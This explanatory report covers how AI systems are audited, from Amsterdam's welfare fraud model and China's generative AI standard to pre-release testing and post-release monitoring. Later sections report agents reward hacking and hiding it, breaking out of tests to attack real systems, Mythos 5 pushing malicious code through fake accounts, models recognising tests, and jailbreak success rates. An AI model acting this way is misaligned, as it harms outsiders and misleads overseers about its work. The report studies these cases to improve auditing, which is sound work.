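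Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. Staff still made the final decision. The city left out gender, nationality and age, but the remaining information could correlate with them. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could also have learned earlier investigators' prejudices.

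The results for the original model show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of all applicants did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| What share of the applicants who didn't need investigating did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| What share of the applicants it flagged didn't need investigating? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

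Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data counted as worth investigating. Because these base rates differ so much, the model could not have produced equal results for both groups on every measure.

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-check the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

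The city also measured bias among its human caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among the others, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between a migration background and a faulty application.

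This worked by the city's chosen measure, as Western and non-Western applicants were now about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap on the table's last measure grew substantially, and the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city hadn't tested.

Lighthouse describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. That is too strong if it means that every improvement on one measure worsens another, because a more accurate model can improve on several at once. The mathematical result is that groups with different base rates cannot be equal on all the measures.

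In the live pilot, in spring and summer 2023, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. This time, it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but according to Lighthouse, it led to more of them and was barely better than the old process at finding applications worth investigating.

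The city's own account, on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable and presents the final evaluation as a partial success. The model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile, but those of its bias may be compatible, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for measuring bias. Suppose 800 women and 800 men had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 122 of the women and 100 of the men. Women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.95 to 1.56, which includes 1, or no difference.

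The pilot also differed from the training data. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. Lighthouse thinks that this difference may explain why the model flagged too many people and that a higher threshold could have fixed the problem. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't rule out that the model was discriminating. Project staff had wanted perhaps another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

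Stopping was defensible, since a mistake could bring an investigator to someone's door and the city couldn't show that the model helped. But the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased. If it had set a pass mark for them too, it might have had to change both the model and the caseworkers' process. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still contains the city's claim that the model treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

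### Who should choose the measure

The choice of measure determines who is harmed by a tool's mistakes, so someone accountable to the public should make it. A legislature or regulator could choose a measure for each type of use. The best measure for welfare checks, where the most harmful mistake is a wrong investigation, may be a poor one for hiring, where the most harmful mistake is a wrong rejection. Where the law leaves the choice open, the organisation that uses the tool should consult the people affected and then choose the measure publicly before the test.

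Auditors shouldn't choose the fairness measure on their own. Given the original Smart Check results, one auditor could have reported bias against non-Dutch applicants and another bias against Dutch applicants, and both would have calculated correctly, using different measures. A client who pays for the audit may also look for an auditor who prefers a measure that the tool passes. The auditor should calculate all the common measures, judge the tool against the one that the authority or deployer fixed in advance, and publish the other results so that readers can see what that measure leaves out.

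Amsterdam made its choice carefully but mostly inside the administration. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, told journalists that councillors learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. She said questions such as what counts as bias are "where politics comes in, or ethics".

The city had consulted its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, much earlier. In March 2022 the group asked the city to stop, arguing that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables, including age, and carried on. The group objected to having the model at all, so no measure of fairness could have resolved its objection.

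### China's test for generative AI services

In China, the state has written many of the pass marks itself. The national standard for generative AI services, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion and supports their registration with the authorities. Developers can use it to assess their own services, and regulators and outside testers can use it as a reference.

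The standard lists 31 risks in five categories:

- **Violating "socialist core values"** (8 risks). These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, and false and harmful information.
- **Discrimination** (9 risks), for example by ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation or health.
- **Commercial violations** (5 risks), such as disclosing trade secrets or infringing intellectual property.
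- **Violating other people's rights** (7 risks), including privacy and reputation.
- **Failing the needs of sensitive services** such as medicine and finance (2 risks), through seriously inaccurate or useless answers.

A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two categories and 20 on each of the others. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It must update these banks monthly. The tester then draws samples:

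| What the tester checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% show none of the 31 risks |
| Answers to risky questions, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |
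| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The two refusal tests complement each other, because a model that refused everything would pass the first but fail the second. The questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by blocking every mention of politics. The tester must also find the answers acceptable.

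Testers still check much of the standard through documents and interviews. For instance, they read at least 10% of a developer's records of checks on data sources, and interview the person responsible for intellectual property to see whether they understand the job. For other requirements, the standard replaces a vague aim with a number that anyone can check. If a service has a menu option to stop it training on what users type, for example, that option must be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

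A model can meet the overall pass mark of 90% while failing badly on one risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could give sexist answers to all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The pass mark also gives the same weight to an insult and to advice that could injure someone. Separate pass marks for each risk would solve the first problem but would require larger samples.

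The discrimination test checks what a model writes, so it could easily miss the kind of bias that matters at C. If B's tool ranked women slightly lower on average, no single answer would contain anything discriminatory, and the bias would show only when somebody compared many rankings.

The political questions show that a precise test can serve a bad requirement. The tester counts criticism that "harms the national image" by the same method as gender discrimination, and an accurate answer about China's history might fail. Governments can use pass marks for political control as easily as for fair hiring. Because the audit measures compliance with the standard, its results for the first category partly measure censorship, even if the auditor follows the standard perfectly.

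It is also unclear how strictly the authorities enforce the standard. The American research centre CSET, which translated it, doubts whether the authorities can enforce its more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A tester can run the Chinese question banks without knowing anything about real people. To calculate an impact ratio for ethnic groups, an auditor needs to know which applicants belong to which group. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only on specific grounds. (Sex and age aren't special categories, so C can compare women and men under the ordinary rules.)

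Without such a ground, an employer might know that its tool could be discriminating against an ethnic minority but have no lawful way to check. The AI Act originally provided one only for developers of high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change entered into force on 27 July.

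Recital 9 of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that detecting and correcting bias is a "substantial public interest" because it protects people from discrimination. Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR lets the law permit the use of sensitive data for such an interest, with safeguards. The recital adds that deployers can cause bias too, so C needs this permission as well as B. B can already use the permission to prepare for the duties that begin in December 2027.

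The permission is meant to be exceptional. The company must strictly need the data to detect or correct bias, and Article 4a sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits any re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can see the data, under confidentiality obligations, and the company documents their access.
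- The company doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January for a permission of this kind, limited to what is strictly necessary and with robust safeguards.

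The first condition means B should start by changing the names on invented CVs, which requires no real people's data. But this test wouldn't show what happened to C's actual applicants, so C might have a good case for using real data.

However, C may not have the data. Article 4a allows a company to process information about ethnic origin but doesn't oblige applicants to provide it, and some will refuse to tell an employer who might reject them. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the ratio will be misleading. The article also doesn't require C to look for bias, so an employer that would rather not know can choose not to check. B, as the developer of a high-risk system, will have to.

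The ban on sharing complicates outside audits. B needs to know how its tool treats ethnic groups at C, and an independent auditor would want to check the calculation, but C can't rely on Article 4a to give either of them the applicants' records. Amsterdam's arrangement offers a way round this. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals.

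An auditor could do the same with C, but would have to trust C to run the right code on the right data. Lighthouse acknowledged that the city could have sent it invented numbers, though it saw no sign of this. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An auditor could reduce the risk by watching C run the code, or by adding a few made-up applicants whose results it already knew. The auditor should do this before C deletes the data, because nobody can repeat the test afterwards.

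## Testing general-purpose models before release

An auditor of B's CV tool knows what the tool is for and can therefore tell what would count as a failure. A's model has no single purpose. One customer uses it to rank applicants, another to write banking software, and a student asks it about viruses, so no tester can try every use. Authorities that examine such models before release concentrate instead on a few severe dangers. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, whether its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when given a goal and the tools to pursue it.

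### Capabilities, safeguards and conduct

A test of dangerous capabilities measures what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. In a cyber test, for example, the model might try to break into a mock company network. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found Anthropic's Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack of this kind with some reliability. The attack would take a person about 20 hours.

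A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because it can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers therefore prefer a version with weaker safeguards, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They also need to let the model work for long enough. AISI found that letting an agent use more computing changes its measured capability. (An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser.) A report that a model couldn't complete an attack therefore means little unless it includes how long the testers let the model try.

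Testers check safeguards by leaving them on and trying to get round them. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes such results for dozens of models. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get past the safeguards against chemical weapons misuse has a 1.4% chance of working on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

An attacker can try repeatedly, so the overall chance of success can be higher than these figures. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may close the account of someone who keeps trying. But an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse and share it. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different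 questions, against the best-defended systems.

Tests of conduct look at what a model does when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave it a cyber exercise to see whether it would attack people outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so nobody was at risk. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what a customer would see. An auditor should want results both with and without the filters, because the difference shows how much depends on them.

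Tests of conduct also cover honesty. One AISI benchmark checks, in five languages, whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

A good result on one kind of test can't make up for a bad result on another. For example, strong safeguards against weapons questions don't help an honest user whose agent deletes a colleague's files to finish a job faster.

### The American and British institutes

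In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of this testing. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Agreements made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 continue under revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

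By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Under the agreements, it can test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, staff from other parts of government can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. This is deeper access than most private testers get, at least for capabilities relevant to national security. The total doesn't show how many evaluations found a serious problem or whether any developer changed a release as a result.

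CAISI relies on developers' consent to test their models. When the White House was considering a compulsory review in May, Ball and Frazier examined three laws that might support one and quickly dismissed two. The third, the Defense Production Act, lets the government gather information about industry and direct some production for national defence, but they concluded that none of its powers covered forcing a company to hand over a model. They proposed a voluntary test of two or three weeks before release, and argued that laboratories would agree to it to avoid blame for a cyberattack after skipping a government test. The order the president signed in June also made testing voluntary, at least formally.

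That argument is fairly convincing for a famous laboratory with a reputation to protect, but weaker for a little-known developer or one that plans to publish its weights and disappear.

AISI is a research organisation within a British government department, and it also works with developers voluntarily. It had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and later that year it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart, now called CAISI. AISI publishes its methods and its results on named models. Its work covers cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, safeguards, persuasion, and whether models follow their developers' intentions. It also tests models from companies that don't cooperate. In July 2026, it and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which they found less capable in cyberattacks than the leading closed American models.

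The institute has run cyber tests under deliberately permissive conditions, including access to the open internet and some disabled safety filters. These conditions make the tests more realistic, but the institute discovered in July that they also make them more dangerous.

### The EU AI Office and the Code of Practice

According to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced AI models must notify the Commission of those models, then assess and reduce the models' systemic risks. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Office has received information from these companies and held "technical compliance dialogues" about how they do this. The office now has enforcement powers, but it still prefers to start with these dialogues. If they aren't enough, it can demand access to a model and evaluate it.

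Most of the testing under the EU regime is therefore the developer's job. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice, whose chapter on safety and security names four risks that they must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The Code calls for tests of what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and for developers to check whether their safeguards work and how easily someone could get round them. Testers should try as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would, and should guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They should also include open-ended exploration, since a fixed list of questions covers only the dangers someone has already thought of.

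Developers must normally bring in independent outside evaluators too. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it lets a model reach the public without an outside test.

Under the Code, each developer defines how much risk it will accept and explains why, and the AI Office has to decide whether that is good enough. The Code doesn't set numerical pass marks, as the Chinese standard for generative AI services does.

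### What a clean test can rule out

If an authority runs 3,000 independent tests on a model and finds no failures, it can calculate the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result, but it can't conclude that the model never fails.

If the model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

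If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A model with that failure rate would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty. If people used it a million times a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million uses |
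|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But an authority that wanted to rule out more than one failure a day would need three million tests without a failure. At a minute per answer, a person would need 50,000 hours to check them all, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Software can check answers much faster, but its mistakes also weaken the result. If it detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

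A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 0.16% for 3,000 tests. A might then correct the fault and ask to repeat the tests. The authority should agree only if it uses new tests, since A could have adjusted the model to the old ones.

A thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if they were clumsy summaries, but even one could be a catastrophe if it gave someone workable instructions for a biological weapon. For the worst harms, no practical number of passed tests is enough, so an authority needs another kind of argument. One option is to show that the model can't do the dangerous task even when experts try hard to make it. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in November 2024, using cyberattacks as its subject. This kind of argument doesn't depend on how many people use the model, but it no longer applies once a model can do the task.

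### When test cases don't represent use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble the uses the authority cares about. Neither condition is easy to meet for a model like A's.

Tests aren't independent if they are variations of the same situation. Suppose the 3,000 tests were 100 situations, each worded 30 ways. If the model reacts in much the same way to every wording, the authority has learned about as much as it would from 100 tests, and the bound would be nearer 3% than 0.1%.

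Use also differs from testing in ways that a larger sample can't correct. An agent may work for hours with access to email and payment systems after being tested for ten minutes without either. People also change how they use a model after release, sometimes because they discover it is good at something nobody tested. An attacker will repeat whichever request works, unlike a random user.

A search of many transcripts can still miss a serious incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during cyber tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2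 million that possibly involved internet access, and found no other case as serious.

Most of the runs probably gave the model no opportunity to cause such an incident, since a model without internet access can't break into anyone's system. The overall figure of about one incident in 120 million runs is therefore misleading. All four incidents came from tests by the same evaluation partner, which had connected the models to the open internet by mistake. In one of AISI's own cyber challenges, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Neither figure is the rate for ordinary customers. The useful rate is how often a model misbehaves when it has both a reason and the means to do so, and testers have to create those situations deliberately.

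### Cheating

Testers say an agent cheats when it gets a good score without properly doing the task, which researchers call "reward hacking". *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

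Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In the results, published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

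Models from one company can also differ a lot. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two Google models whose reports appeared within a week of each other. An auditor who had examined Google's procedures and tested Neon would still have to test Hydrogen.

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happened in. A model could reach 0.8% by cheating rarely in all of them, or by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the rest. The second pattern would be much worse for a customer whose work resembled that scenario. The 25 scenarios are also a small selection of what people ask agents to do, so 0.8% isn't an estimate of how often Astra cheats its users. Still, the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain the wide gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

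Cheating also distorts tests of capability. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) described an experiment with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions and reading answers from the test system's files. Some models' scores were up to five times too high.

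Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in a third version warned them that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more than before. So a developer can reduce cheating considerably by forbidding it, but an auditor can't assume that models will obey.

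Cheating on a safety test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and it can also hide later progress. If a model scored 40% by cheating last year and scores 40% without cheating this year, it has become much more capable, but its score has not changed. A model that gets into the test system to find an answer has not shown the skill that the testers were measuring, but it has shown another that they may care about more. InternetUA reports that in July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cyber evaluation.

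To find cheating, auditors should read what the agent did, at least for the tasks it passed. CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, according to NIST. The tool looks for, among other things, "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. People checked every case of successful cheating the tool found, but NIST warns that it may have missed others. An auditor should therefore report the share of tasks a model passed, the share it passed without cheating, and how the auditor looked for cheating.

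### What a model says and what it does

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test and contained the incident within about an hour. Agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the test's 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) investigated further in October, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but no harm resulted.

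The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The model also often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. Both problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

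An auditor who had only questioned the model about its values would have recorded the right answers. The same could happen with a less dramatic use. Suppose B builds an agent on A's model to check applicants' references, and an auditor asks the agent whether it would ever record a check it hadn't made. Even if it answers no, the auditor still has to give it 50 references, make some referees impossible to reach, and compare its records with the calls it made. Karvonen and Marks found a similar gap between models' written reasoning and their hiring decisions.

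A model's statements about its values are still worth recording because they can help the developer choose a fix. If a model can explain why an act would be wrong but does it anyway, a better explanation of the rule probably won't help. The developer has to change the model's behavior or block the act with controls outside the model.

One can reasonably object that a model which believes its victims are imaginary hasn't shown that it would hurt real ones. In the four incidents that Anthropic described, Claude had good reason to believe this at the start, because its instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic at first relied heavily on this point. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals,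 but later walked back the letter.

The objection is weaker for Mythos 5 in the replays, because it often attacked where its answer to a direct question was that real people would be harmed. A model that can always find a bad reason to think its victims are imaginary is dangerous to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, though evaluators should give the behaviour more weight when the model had good evidence that the people were real.

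A model may recognise a test and behave better in it than it would in real use, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were in a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

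A live environment is more convincing to the model than a simulation, but it can harm outsiders, as happened in July. The institute has since tightened its security, and its test of GPT-6 Astra was fully simulated, which avoids that risk. When testing for conduct that could hurt people outside the test, an authority should accept the less realistic simulation and supplement it with other evidence, such as records from use inside the company.

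### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer can combine all of this evidence into a single argument that its models are safe enough, which outsiders can then judge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model. If it had missed this, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It concludes that the overall risk was low.

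The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. This is close to an inability argument, so it supports the conclusion for those models but gives little reason to think the risk would be low with stronger ones.

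The reviewers were much more critical of the evidence that the models were well aligned, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

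This review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for it. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. A government would be unlikely to want to give a company it audits a veto, even one the company never uses, because readers can't see vetoed reviews.

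METR had more information in November, when it reviewed the same report's section on AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so they don't show how much the extra access changed METR's judgement.

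Evaluators have less time when they test a model before its release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning, for its pre-release assessment. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR wasn't paid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An assessment like this can catch an obvious jump in ability, but METR would have had little chance of finding errors in Anthropic's own figures in ten days.

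## Auditing systems already in use

A test result describes one version of a system, used by particular people on particular inputs. All three change after release, so a tool that passes every test in January can treat applicants badly by June.

A may update the model that B's tool runs on, and applicants may change how they write their CVs. B may also have tested the tool with employers who hire accountants and then sold it to a hospital that hires nurses.

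C's recruiters may also start to defer to the tool. Suppose the tool gives a low rank to 10% of suitable applicants, and the recruiters find half of them by reading far down the list. C then overlooks 5% of its suitable applicants. After six months of good shortlists, the recruiters trust the ranking and find only one in ten of those ranked low, so C overlooks 9%. A test of the tool alone would not detect this, because the tool's accuracy has not changed.

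### Logs and monitoring plans

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Six months is short for hiring, because if C recruits graduates every September and an inspector arrives the following May, C may already have lawfully deleted all the logs from that round.

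The Act lists what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and who verified the match, but it has no such list for hiring tools. A useful log at C would record the versions of B's tool and A's model, the job description, each applicant's rank, which CVs the recruiters opened, and when they overruled the ranking. Without the version numbers, an auditor who finds that rejections of older applicants jumped in March can't tell whether an update came at the same time.

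Someone also has to review the logs. Under Article 72, B must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how its tool performs for as long as the tool is in use. A plan to "monitor fairness regularly" is too vague to be much use. A better plan specifies a measure, how often B calculates it, what result triggers action, and who then acts.

If B checks the trigger every month by comparing the selection rates of women and men, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Staff who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real one. B could cut the monthly chance to about 0.4% to keep the yearly chance near 5%, but would then take longer to detect a real problem, especially at a small employer.

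### Incident reports and their deadlines

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Act also sets final deadlines, counted from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for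 its signatories.

| What happened | High-risk systems | General-purpose models under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

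For high-risk systems, the two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states. A developer can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The developer must investigate, but it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

These deadlines suit a power cut or a faulty medical device better than a hiring tool. Illegal discrimination by B's tool could count as a serious incident, but it might go on for months before anyone compared the selection rates. C must tell B immediately if it identifies a serious incident, but C may not be checking for discrimination either. The outer limit runs from when B becomes aware of the incident, so B could avoid reporting by never checking. An authority should therefore treat a monitoring plan without a regular check for discrimination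 as a fault in itself. It should also be careful when comparing developers by their number of reports, because a developer with none may be checking less thoroughly.

(B has until December 2027, when the duties for hiring tools begin.)

### Checking a sample of decisions

An auditor can look for harm that nobody has noticed yet by drawing a random sample of decisions and having an expert judge each one. At C, the sample should include many low-ranked applicants, because the tool's worst mistakes probably involve CVs that nobody opened.

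Utah has built this kind of checking into a medical pilot (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments from a short list of skin products without a doctor's visit. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

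If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the 3/*n* rule gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3%. With no errors among 500, the bound is about 0.6%. At that rate, 60 of the next 10,000 patients would get a wrong prescription, which may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but not for a drug that can kill.

The weekly sample is mainly useful for noticing changes. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update makes 1% of all prescriptions wrong. The physician has an 18% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. That chance would reach 95% after 15 weeks, when the physician would have checked 300 prescriptions and about 30 patients would have received a wrong one. Checking more prescriptions for a few weeks after every update would shorten the delay.

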